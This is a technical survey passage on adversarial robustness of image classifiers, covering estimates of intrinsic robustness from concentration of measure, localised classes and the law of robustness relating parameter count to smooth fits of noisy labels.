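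The algorithm needs the true label of every input it tries, to check whether the classifier is wrong. It also needs a source of fresh inputs from the same distribution, with independent coordinates. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and Etesami and colleagues say that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* notes that Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's result left open other distributions and other measures of distance, such as $\ell_\infty$. That 2019 paper proposes a formal definition that counts a classifier as robust if no attacker with limited computing power can reliably find the errors, even if they exist.

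## Whether real images meet the assumptions of those proofs

The impossibility proofs apply to distributions in which even small sets expand quickly. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, so researchers test this condition on samples. They look for a set that contains a given share of the images and expands as slowly as possible. Suppose they find a set that contains 5% of the images and whose expansion contains 6%. A classifier that was wrong on exactly this set would withstand attack on 94% of images, so concentration would not explain why real classifiers do much worse.

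### Estimating concentration from samples

For an error rate $\alpha$ and a distance $\varepsilon$, let

$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\inf\{\mu(E_\varepsilon):\mu(E)\ge\alpha\}.$$

Under the error-region definition, every classifier with an error rate of at least $\alpha$ has an adversarial risk of at least $h$. The best robustness such a classifier could reach, called the intrinsic robustness, is therefore $1-h$.

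A search over all possible sets is useless with a finite sample. Two photographs are rarely within 8/255 of each other in every pixel value, so if $E$ were any 5% of the sampled images, its expansion would reach almost none of the others. The estimate of $h$ would then be about 5% whatever the distribution. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, therefore restrict the search to simple shapes. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $E$ is everything outside a collection of $T$ boxes, and for $\ell_2$ attacks it is a union of $T$ balls. They prove that the smallest expansion in the sample converges to $h$ if $T$ grows slowly enough that there are always at least $T^4$ samples. The proof requires the expanded sets to be simple too. When they tried sets defined by a neural network, the results on training images did not carry over to new images.

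Even the best collection of boxes is too hard to find exactly, so the algorithm approximates it. It picks out the images in the densest regions, groups them into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and treats everything outside the boxes as the error set. It then measures what fraction of separate test images fall in the set and in its expansion.

A slowly expanding set shows, up to sampling error, that $h$ is no larger than the probability of the set's expansion, but the search can miss such a set even when one exists. Apart from sampling error, the estimate of intrinsic robustness can therefore be too low but not too high.

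On MNIST, with an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 0.3, they found a set with 1.35% of the images that expanded to 8.28%. An adversarially trained network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018 did not do much worse, with an error rate of 1.20% that rose to 10.70% under attack. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, a set with 14.22% of the images expanded to 29.21%, while Madry's network had an error rate of 12.70% that rose to 52.96% under attack.

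### Half-spaces expand more slowly

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found much slower expansion by searching a simpler family. They first extended the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to Gaussian distributions with any covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and to $\ell_p$ distances with $p\ge2$, including $\ell_\infty$:

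$$\mu(E_\varepsilon)\ge\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu(E))+\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\Sigma^{1/2}\|_p}\right),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_p$ is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector in that norm. For a standard Gaussian and $\ell_\infty$ distance, the slowest-expanding set contains the inputs with one coordinate beyond a threshold. The counterexample to Dohmatob's $\ell_\infty$ bound was a set of this kind.

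Half-spaces are also easy to work with, because expanding one gives another half-space. Under $\ell_\infty$, a point outside the half-space $w\cdot x+b\le0$ is at distance $(w\cdot x+b)/\|w\|_1$ from it, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A good $w$ has a small $\|w\|_1$, but the images still vary a lot along it. The algorithm starts from the principal components, the directions in which the images vary most, and raises their entries to various powers, which shifts the weight onto fewer pixels.

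Prescott and colleagues checked the method on 30,000 samples from a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions. With $\alpha=\frac12$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the true value of $h$ is 84.13%, and their estimate was 84.18%. For the method with boxes, the expansion of every set it found contained all the samples.

On CIFAR-10, they found a half-space containing 5.22% of the images, and expanding it by a distance of 8/255 raised that share to only 6.28%. Intrinsic robustness at an error rate of 5% is therefore at least about 93.7%, close to the ceiling of 95%. Their theorem for all half-spaces at once needs a number of samples proportional to $n\log n/\delta^2$ for an accuracy of $\delta$, or about 250 million for an accuracy of 1% even if the unspecified constant is only 1. The lower bound of 93.7% doesn't depend on that theorem, because the algorithm chooses its half-space without using the 30,000 test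 images. The sampling error is therefore only about 0.14 percentage points.

As in the cube, a set defined by a single pixel value expands slowly under $\ell_\infty$. If that value is spread evenly over the 256 brightness levels and $E$ contains the 5% of images where it is darkest, a change of 8 levels brings only another 3% of images into $E$. Concentration alone therefore doesn't force classifiers to be fragile. But no realistic classifier makes its mistakes on exactly those images, so the estimate leaves open how robust a classifier with more ordinary mistakes could be.

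### Errors that a classifier might really make

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, make the same objection with two Gaussian clusters, one for each class. The slowest-expanding set is a half-space on the side of one cluster away from the other, where the correct label is most obvious. Trained classifiers, however, make most of their mistakes near the boundary between the clusters. The function $h$ does not reflect this difference because it depends only on the inputs, and would stay the same even if we reassigned every label at random.

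They therefore restrict the search to sets of ambiguous images. Let $\eta_y(x)$ be the share of people who give image $x$ the label $y$, and let $c(x)$ be its official label. The label uncertainty of $x$ is

$$1-\eta_{c(x)}(x)+\max_{y\ne c(x)}\eta_y(x).$$

An image's label uncertainty is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone agrees on a different label. For an image labelled "cat" that 60% of people call a cat and 40% call a dog, it is 0.8. The human labels come from CIFAR-10H, which covers the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

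The average uncertainty is below 0.1 over all the test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that the best robust models of the time misclassified. When Zhang and Evans required the error set to have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17, their estimate of intrinsic robustness fell from about 90% to about 82%, for an error rate of 8% and a distance of 8/255. The 90% estimate comes from half-spaces and the 82% estimate from unions of cubes, so the uncertainty requirement may not account for the whole drop.

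Zhang and Evans describe the 82% as the most robustness one can hope for, but like the other estimates it comes from a heuristic search, and finding a better set of ambiguous images would raise it. The best model they compared it with had a robust accuracy of 66%.

Removing ambiguous images also helps less than the estimate might suggest. When Zhang and Evans let a robust classifier abstain on the 2% of images with the highest uncertainty, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. It would have risen only to 60.7% if the classifier had failed on all of those images. The classifier did fail on most of them, but they are too few to explain a failure rate of 40%.

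| Sets searched | Data and size of attack | Error rate | Estimated intrinsic robustness | Best robust accuracy for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside of boxes | MNIST, 0.3 | 1.4% | 91.7% | 89.3% (2018) |
| Half-spaces | MNIST, 0.3 | 1.3% | 98.3% | 89.3% (2018) |
| Outside of boxes | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 14.2% | 70.8% | 47.0% (2018) |
| Half-spaces | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.2% | 93.7% | 66% (2021) |
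| Cubes, ambiguous images | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 8% | 82% | 66% (2021) |

Models have improved since then. In April 2026, the top entry for this attack on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, had an accuracy of 73.71% under attack and 93.68% without it. The entry is a large network from 2024, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

Its error rate of 6.3% is below the 8% that Zhang and Evans assumed, but allowing a lower error rate can only raise the intrinsic robustness, so the remaining gap is at least 8 percentage points by their estimate and 20 by the half-space estimate. The gap may be larger, because measured robust accuracy can only fall when someone finds a better attack. The second entry on the leaderboard had 75.28% accuracy against AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design reduced that to 73.10%.

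### Localised classes

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, looked for general conditions under which a robust classifier exists. Their answer uses localised distributions, which they call "concentrated". A class is localised if at least $1-\delta$ of its probability lies in a set of volume at most $Ce^{-n\varepsilon}$.

The result assumes that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, far enough inside that no attack leaves the ball. If some classifier has an adversarial risk of at most $\delta$ at $\ell_2$ distance $\varepsilon$, then at least one class must be localised, with $C$ equal to the volume of the region $A$ where the classifier assigns that class's label.

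To prove this, let $A^-$ be the part of $A$ that is at least $\varepsilon$ from the outside. An input of the class withstands every attack only if it lies in $A^-$, so for at least one class $A^-$ must contain $1-\delta$ of the probability. Expanding $A^-$ by $\varepsilon$ gives a set that still fits inside $A$. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which bounds the volume of an expansion from below, then gives

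$$\mathrm{Vol}(A^-)\le(1-\varepsilon)^n\,\mathrm{Vol}(A)\le e^{-n\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{Vol}(A).$$

High-dimensional data meet this condition easily. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $n=3{,}072$, the class must fit into about $10^{-133}$ of the volume of $A$. The assumption that no attack leaves the ball confines all the data to a ball of radius 0.9, which has only $10^{-141}$ of the volume of the full ball. Unless $A$ is also a tiny part of the ball, this assumption alone ensures that the class is localised. Finding that real classes are localised is therefore weak evidence that a robust classifier exists.

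Localisation is also not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues add a separation condition. Suppose that each class $k$ has a set $S_k$ containing at least $1-\delta$ of its probability, and that at most $\gamma$ of its probability lies within $2\varepsilon$ of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has adversarial risk of at most $\delta+\gamma$ at distance $\varepsilon$. It labels a point $k$ if the point is within $\varepsilon$ of $S_k$ and of no other class's set. This construction relies on the separation and never uses the volume of $S_k$.

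In one of their examples, the data lie on a unit sphere. The first class clusters around a point $P$, with distances from $P$ uniform between 0 and 0.1, and the second class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class is infinite at $P$, so Shafahi and colleagues' bound for the sphere does not constrain this example. A single flat cut at distance 0.1 from $P$ separates the classes. An attack of length 0.01 defeats this classifier on a tenth of the first class and, in high dimensions, on almost none of the second.

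Gilmer and colleagues' concentric spheres also satisfy the condition for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.15, yet the networks trained on them were fragile. The theorem guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but not that training will find it.

### Volume at different resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation in three collections of images: 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes, and 17,411 synthetic pictures from 10 image generators, where the task is to identify the generator. They shrank the originals to several sizes to vary the number of pixels without changing the subject.

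For each class, they computed the principal components and drew the smallest box along those axes that contained all its images. They then calculated the exponent

$$\lambda=-\frac{\ln(\text{volume of the box})}{n}.$$

The quantity $e^{-\lambda}$ is the geometric mean of the box's side lengths, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over the classes, followed by the exponent for all the classes together.

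| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 | All classes together, 32 → 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 | 0.43 → 2.31 |
| Food | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 0.65 → 1.86 |
| Image generators | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 1.17 → 2.46 |

For the seeds, the average box side shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05. The boxes for the whole datasets shrink almost as much, so most of the shrinkage is not specific to a class. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, especially at high resolution, so images of any kind vary very little in most directions.

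The cube theorem gives no useful bound for these classes because their density is too high. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also correct an error in the published theorem. Its proof gives $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$ where the statement has $e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}$, so for a class spread evenly over the cube, the distance that covers 99% of inputs is 0.95 instead of 0.71. With the corrected formula, the theorem gives a useful bound for a class only if the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds about $\lambda/\pi$. For the seeds at 32 × 32, this means a typical change of half the brightness range, which is enough to turn any picture grey. Successful attacks typically change pixel values by a thousandth to a hundredth of the range.

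The volumes are much less certain than they look in the table. A box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions, and at 96 × 96 there are 27,648 dimensions but only 300 photographs of each kind of seed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made 100 altered copies of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They describe this as a numerical device, not an attempt to sample the true distribution. The copies may add variation that real photographs lack, and 300 originals are too few to show all the variation that exists.

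The number of images per class also stayed at around 30,000 while the dimensions rose ninefold. When there are barely more images than dimensions, the box is too thin in its narrowest directions. For independent Gaussian data, this effect alone would raise $\lambda$ by nearly 0.4 between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96, a modest part of the 2.11 increase for the seeds. But altered copies of the same photographs are far from independent, so the real effect may be larger.

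The definition of localisation requires a box to contain most new images of the same class, but a box drawn around the available images may not. For Gaussian data at 96 × 96, almost every new point would fall outside it. The concentration estimates avoid this problem by using separate test images, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report no such check. The true classes are very probably localised anyway, because the condition is easy to meet, but the exponents don't reliably measure how localised they are.

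### Whether larger images are easier to attack

Because the theorems do not cover such data, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked real classifiers at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They tested 192 networks, combining four network designs, four types of training or defence (ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input and input denoising), three datasets and the four image sizes. For each network, they recorded the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value, at which a gradient attack had succeeded on 90% of the images that the network classified correctly.

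The required MSE was generally much lower at 400 pixels than at 64. For the most robust network at each size, it fell by a factor of about 15 on the seeds, 6 on the food and 23 on the image generators. The paper concludes that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of dimensions grows.

The impossibility theorems bound the total $\ell_2$ length of the attack, which is $\sqrt{n\times\text{MSE}}$, where $n$ is the number of input values per image. Increasing the size of a color image from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels raises $n$ from 12,288 to 480,000, a factor of 39. At the larger size, an attack of the same length would have 1/39 of the MSE, and an attack with the same MSE would be 6.25 times as long.

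| Network and dataset | MSE at 64 pixels | MSE at 400 pixels | Length at 64 | Length at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary training, seeds | $1.74\times10^{-6}$ | $1.73\times10^{-7}$ | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, food | $3.16\times10^{-4}$ | $5.68\times10^{-5}$ | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, image generators | $5.15\times10^{-5}$ | $2.19\times10^{-7}$ | 0.80 | 0.32 |

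For CLIP, the MSE fell tenfold while the length of the attack roughly doubled. The length rose for all 16 combinations of network and defence on both the seeds and the food. On the image generators it fell for seven of the 16, and all seven used MobileNets or ResNet-50s. That task may depend on faint traces in the fine detail, which a small change can erase or imitate.

Whether larger images are easier to attack thus depends on the measure. They were harder to attack in most of these experiments by the total length of the change, but easier by MSE, which is the better measure of how visible the change is. The length of the image grows about 6.25-fold when the same scene has 39 times as many pixels, so a lower MSE means that the attack is a smaller fraction of the image.

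The same ambiguity affects targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the cube theorem to them. If every label covers at least a share $V_0$ of the cube, the extra distance needed to reach a chosen label is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac1\pi\ln\frac1{V_0}},$$

which is 0.86 for ten labels of equal volume and 1.48 for a thousand. This extra distance doesn't grow with $n$, so it becomes negligible compared with an attack of fixed MSE. The theorem still requires a bounded density, however, and is as vacuous for real images as the original.

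In the experiments, targeted attacks on the most robust networks needed on average 3.8 times the MSE of untargeted attacks for seeds at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400 pixels. For food the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6, but for image generators it started at 3.5 and ended slightly higher, at 3.9. For food, the extra length grew from 1.7 to 3.2 rather than staying constant.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the fall in MSE comes from high-dimensional geometry, the data or the networks. Geometry alone does not make the fall inevitable. A classifier for 256-pixel images could average each 4 × 4 block of pixels and pass the result to a network for 64-pixel images. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attack on this classifier would need at least as high an MSE as an attack on the 64-pixel network. The classifier would lose any accuracy that depends on fine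 detail.

CLIP's resizing is another reason to doubt that the number of dimensions is the cause. CLIP resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so the network itself had 150,528 inputs in every experiment. The experiments differed in how much detail the images contained and how freely the attacker could alter them, since a change to a 64-pixel image becomes smooth when CLIP enlarges the image.

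## How many parameters a smooth fit to noisy labels requires

Even where a robust classifier exists, a model may be too small to represent one that also fits its training data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that this can happen when the training labels are noisy. Memorizing $n$ noisy labels takes roughly $n$ parameters, but memorizing them with a function whose Lipschitz constant stays bounded takes roughly $nd$, where $d$ is the input dimension. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, that means about 154 million parameters instead of 50,000.

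In this result a typical input has length 1, so Gaussian inputs have variance $1/d$ in each coordinate, and the labels lie between −1 and 1. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared error of the best possible prediction. It is 1 if the labels are coin flips between −1 and 1. A model fits below the noise level if its mean squared error on the training data is at most $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$, which it can achieve only by memorizing some of the noise. With high probability, every such function $f$ in a class with $p$ parameters satisfies

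$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge C\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

for some constant $C$, up to logarithmic factors. Bubeck and Sellke call this the law of robustness.

### A union bound over functions

The simplest case has Gaussian inputs, coin-flip labels and an exact fit. Fix one function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ before drawing the data, and suppose its mean is at most 0. (If the mean is positive, swap the two labels.) To match a label of +1, $f$ must exceed its mean by at least 1. By the Gaussian bound, this happens at a random input with probability at most $e^{-d/2L^2}$. For $L=5$ and $d=3{,}072$, that is about $2\times10^{-27}$. Around half of the $n$ examples have the label +1, and they are independent, so $f$ fits them all with probability at most about

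$$e^{-nd/4L^2}.$$

Because $f$ depends on the training data, the bound has to cover every function that training could produce. By a union bound over a class of $N$ functions, a fit is very unlikely unless $L$ is at least about $\frac12\sqrt{nd/\ln N}$.

A network whose $p$ parameters are 32-bit numbers can represent at most $2^{32p}$ functions, so $\ln N$ is at most $22.2p$ and $L$ must be at least about $0.11\sqrt{nd/p}$. For real-valued parameters, Bubeck and Sellke cover the parameter space with balls so small that the functions within each one hardly differ. The number of balls is at most $(1+60WJ/\varepsilon)^p$, where $W$ is the diameter of the parameter space and $J$ bounds how fast the output changes with the parameters. The logarithm of this bound is $p$ times a factor that stays modest if the weights are at most polynomial in $n$ and $d$ and the network is not too deep.

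For an approximate fit, each label is written as its expected value given the input plus a noise term $z_i$. If the training error is below the noise level by $\varepsilon$, the average of $f(x_i)z_i$ must be at least $\varepsilon/4$. But a fixed smooth function is nearly constant on concentrated data, so this average is close to a constant times the average noise, which is close to zero. The rest of the argument is the same, with worse constants.

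The theorem also covers data that is not concentrated as a whole but is a mixture of concentrated clusters, such as one for each class, if there are far fewer clusters than examples. Compressing a large network into a small one does not avoid the bound. If only $s$ of the $p$ parameters are non-zero, $s$ replaces $p$ in the bound, and the size of the original network enters only through a logarithm.

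### A construction that matches the bound

The bound cannot be improved beyond constant and logarithmic factors. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so one can place a smooth bump at each training point, with height equal to its label, without overlap. The sum of the bumps fits every label and has a bounded Lipschitz constant. It has $n(d+1)$ parameters, which are the coordinates and label of each point.

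With fewer parameters, one can project the inputs onto a fixed subspace of $p/n$ dimensions and place the bumps there. The projection shrinks distances between points by a factor of about $\sqrt{nd/p}$, so the bumps must be steeper by the same factor, which matches the increase in the bound.

### The numbers for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues, who adversarially trained networks of different sizes on MNIST. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.

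MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so $nd$ is 47 million. But images do not fill the space of pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke replace 784 with an "effective dimension" between 15 and 150, and the law then requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. They conclude that the law is much closer to the experiments than the rule of one parameter per example, which would give 60,000. However, their range spans a factor of ten, and the networks reached 90% with a fifth of the parameters at its lower end.

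"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. The estimate multiplies the 14 million images by an effective dimension about two orders of magnitude smaller than the 200,000 input values. The paper raises the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not yet exist simply because networks were too small.

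That conclusion depends on the values used for effective dimension and dataset size. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. The full ImageNet collection has 14 million images, but researchers usually train robust networks on the 1,000-class subset, which has 1.28 million training images.

| Training images | Effective dimension | Parameters required |
|---|---|---|
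| 14 million | 700 to 7,000 | 10 to 100 billion |
| 14 million | 40 | 560 million |
| 1.28 million | 700 to 7,000 | 0.9 to 9 billion |
| 1.28 million | 40 | 51 million |

With an effective dimension of 40, networks of the time were already large enough. Bubeck and Sellke have a reason to use a higher value, since data on a sphere of radius $r<1$ behave as if their dimension were $d/r^2$. They call the whole comparison "highly speculative" and also note that the experiments measured accuracy on test images under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, while the law concerns training error and the $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant.

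These figures also omit the constants, which are large. Suppose a network with 32-bit parameters fits coin-flip labels on 50,000 Gaussian inputs in 3,072 dimensions. Inputs with opposite labels are typically about 1.4 apart, so any fit needs a Lipschitz constant of about 1.4. The bound $0.11\sqrt{nd/p}$ exceeds that only for networks with fewer than about 870,000 parameters, far below $nd$. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives explicit constants for the general theorem. With them, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for a dataset the size of MNIST exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than 50 parameters, even if the labels are pure noise. The law describes how the required number of parameters grows with $n$ and $d$, but an estimate for a particular dataset relies on the guess that the true constant is near 1.

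### Two-layer networks with weights of any size

The law began as a conjecture in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020) that any two-layer network with $k$ neurons that fits $n$ random labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{n/k}$. Each neuron has about $d$ weights, so $p\approx kd$ and the formula agrees with the later one. One neuron for every $d$ examples is enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit needs about one neuron per example. In their experiments, the steepest gradient they found stayed roughly constant as $d$ grew when $k=n$, and rose in proportion to $\sqrt d$ when $k=10n/d$.

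The conjecture allows weights of any size, but Bubeck and Sellke's proof requires bounded weights because it covers the parameter space with a finite number of small balls, which is impossible if the space is unbounded. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) also settles only the case of bounded weights. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation.

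His proof covers the set of functions instead of the set of weights. A ReLU neuron is linear on each side of a hyperplane and has a kink along it. After merging neurons that share a hyperplane, one can write the network as

$$f(x)=v\cdot x+c+\sum_j\alpha_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_j\cdot x-t_j),$$

where each $u_j$ has length 1 and all the hyperplanes are different. Now choose a point on the $j$th hyperplane that lies on none of the others. Near this point every other neuron is linear, so when $x$ crosses the hyperplane in the direction $u_j$, the slope of $f$ jumps by exactly $\alpha_j$. The slopes on both sides lie between $-L$ and $L$, so $|\alpha_j|\le2L$.

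Kinks on different hyperplanes therefore cannot cancel. Two neurons with coefficients of 10,000 and −10,000 and nearly identical hyperplanes cancel almost everywhere, but $f$ is steep in the thin strip between the hyperplanes. A network with a small Lipschitz constant may have huge original weights, but the coefficients in this formula are bounded, so a finite covering exists and the union bound works as before.

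The argument needs real kinks. With a smooth activation $\psi$, the two-neuron function

$$\frac{\psi(u\cdot x+\eta)-\psi(u\cdot x)}{\eta}$$

can stay smooth as $\eta$ shrinks, although its coefficients grow without limit. The conjecture is still open for most such networks.

It is also unknown whether two-layer networks much narrower than $n$ can get close to the bound. Shmalo constructs a ReLU network with $2n$ neurons that fits the labels with a Lipschitz constant below 5. He also trained networks on 192 points in 24 dimensions while penalizing steepness. Increasing the width from 24 to 384 neurons lowered the steepest measured slope only from 5.5 to 4.8, while $\sqrt{n/k}$ fell from 2.8 to 0.7.

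### Three layers and one enormous parameter

With three layers and unbounded weights, the law can fail. Bubeck and Sellke construct a network with a single adjustable parameter $a$. The signs of the $d$ coordinates divide the sphere into $2^d$ regions, which can be labeled −1 or 1 in $2^{2^d}$ ways. The fixed part of the network contains one function for each labeling, and $a$ sets the last layer's weights to select one of them. If $n$ is at most $2^d/100$, at least three quarters of the training points are very probably alone in their regions, so some value of $a$ fits the labels of all these points. The network's Lipschitz constant is at most of order $d^{3/2}$, whereas the law with $p=1$ would require $\sqrt{nd}$, which can be exponentially large in $d$.

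The union bound is uninformative here because one parameter that ranges up to $2^{2^d}$ can index that many different functions. The construction does not work on a real computer, where a 32-bit value of $a$ can select only about four billion functions, enough to memorize about 32 random labels. It also relies on an activation function that Bubeck and Sellke cannot write down explicitly, and they leave open whether ReLU networks can do the same.

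### Steep somewhere or steep at typical inputs

A model with a large Lipschitz constant can still be hard to attack, because the function may be steep only at atypical points. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit all the labels while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. For example, it could be nearly flat except for a narrow spike at each training point. A new input would almost never land near a spike, and an attacker who can change the input only slightly could not reach one.

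von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which they call class stability. This also suits classifiers better, since doubling all the scores doubles the Lipschitz constant without changing any label. They prove that if a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest true error in its class, its stability is at most of order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$ when $p\ge n$ and $d$ is large. With $p$ near $n$, the average distance is therefore at most about $1/\sqrt d$, and a distance comparable to the length of the input takes about $nd$ parameters.

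For a single concentrated distribution, however, extra parameters cannot make a useful classifier that stable. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier gives each of two labels to half of all inputs, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary is at most $0.8/\sqrt d$. In 3,072 dimensions this is 1.4% of an input's typical length, however large the model. A much more stable classifier gives nearly every new input the same label and memorizes the training inputs that have the other label. Von Berg and colleagues' result is more relevant to a mixture in which each class has its own cluster, an extension they mention. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had higher stability and better test accuracy.

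*Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) measures steepness at a new input $z$ by the sensitivity $\|z\|\,\|\nabla f(z)\|$. A model counts as robust if the sensitivity stays bounded as the problem grows. The paper compares two simplified kinds of two-layer network.

In a random-features model, the first layer keeps its random weights and training adjusts only the second. Bombari and colleagues prove that, if the inputs have enough dimensions and the activation has a linear component, the sensitivity at a typical new input is at least of order $n^{1/6}$, however many neurons the network has. This bound grows slowly, since doubling it takes 64 times as much data. The lower bound from the law falls towards zero as $p$ grows, but this one does not, so having more than $nd$ parameters does not guarantee that a model is robust.

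The other model is the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a wide network whose weights barely move during training. If its activation is even ($\psi(-t)=\psi(t)$), the sensitivity is at most of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$, so about $nd$ parameters are enough for a smooth fit. In experiments with random features on Gaussian data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, the even activation $t^2$ also gave much lower sensitivity than the odd activation tanh.

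### Fitting the noise

The law applies only to models that fit noise. If the labels were an exact smooth function of the inputs, a small model might represent that function and fit all the data. The law also does not apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments from 2020 in which early stopping improved robustness.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) cites an estimate that 3.3% of labels in widely used datasets are wrong. If 3.3% of $\pm 1$ labels were flipped at random, $\sigma$ would be 0.36. For an exact fit, $\varepsilon=\sigma^2$, so the factor $\varepsilon/\sigma$ in the law would also be 0.36. The required number of parameters scales with the square of this factor, so it would be about one-eighth of the number required for coin-flip labels.

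### Data that are less concentrated

The factor $d$ comes entirely from the concentration assumption. Wu and colleagues drop it and require only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ then varies by at most $2L$. Averaging over $n$ examples still makes the function unlikely to match the noise, but the exponent in the probability bound is of order $n/L^2$ instead of $nd/L^2$, and the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls to order $\sqrt{n/p}$.

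Wu and colleagues conclude that about $n$ parameters may be enough for a smooth fit, and point to CIFAR-10 models with a million parameters, or 20 per image. A weaker lower bound cannot show on its own that so few are enough, but this is nearly true for some data. If the inputs lie in a subspace with only about $\log n$ dimensions, the construction with bumps needs about $n\log n$ parameters. Wu and colleagues also say that their bound confirms the two-layer conjecture for bounded weights. But the conjecture is stated in terms of the number of neurons, and for a network with $k$ neurons their bound is of order $\sqrt{n/(kd)}$, which is smaller than the conjectured bound by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

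Another lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, of order $n^{1/d}$, holds for any function and any model size. When $n$ points lie in a unit ball in $d$ dimensions, some are within about $n^{-1/d}$ of each other, so a function that fits different labels at such close points must be steep. In 3,072 dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ reaches 2 only with $2^{3072}$ examples, so this bound is too weak to be useful for image datasets unless their effective dimension is very small.

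Peter studies data between these extremes, such as inputs with independent Laplace coordinates, for which the probability of a deviation $t$ falls like $e^{-t}$ instead of $e^{-t^2}$. The original bound still holds if $p$ times its logarithmic factor is at most $61n$. For larger models the guarantee weakens to order $n\sqrt d/p$, and Peter constructs Laplace data for which very large models do no worse than this. A smooth fit to such data may therefore need only about $n\sqrt d$ parameters.

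The law requires every smooth function of the data, including an image's overall brightness, to be nearly constant. Photographs probably meet this requirement much less well than Gaussian data, as their localisation in pixel space suggests. If a tenth of the total variance lay along a single direction, such as brightness, the effective dimension in the bound could be at most about 34, however many pixels the images had. Splitting the images into clusters of similar brightness would raise this dimension, but the theorem allows only a limited number of clusters.

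### From training error to attacked test images

Bubeck and Sellke describe the relation between training error, the Lipschitz constant and accuracy on attacked test images as a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take it up for attacks of $\ell_2$ length at most $\rho$. They compare the squared error under attack on new inputs with the same error on the training set. For a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ that fits the clean training data below the noise level, the difference is at least

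$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}+L\rho\big)^2.$$

No function has an expected error below $\sigma^2$ on new data, with or without an attack. On the training set, an attack can move each prediction by at most $L\rho$, so the error under attack stays low if the function is smooth. The formula gives $\varepsilon$ at $\rho=0$, which is the usual gap from overfitting, and smaller values as $\rho$ grows. The result therefore shows that a gap already present without attacks persists under small ones.

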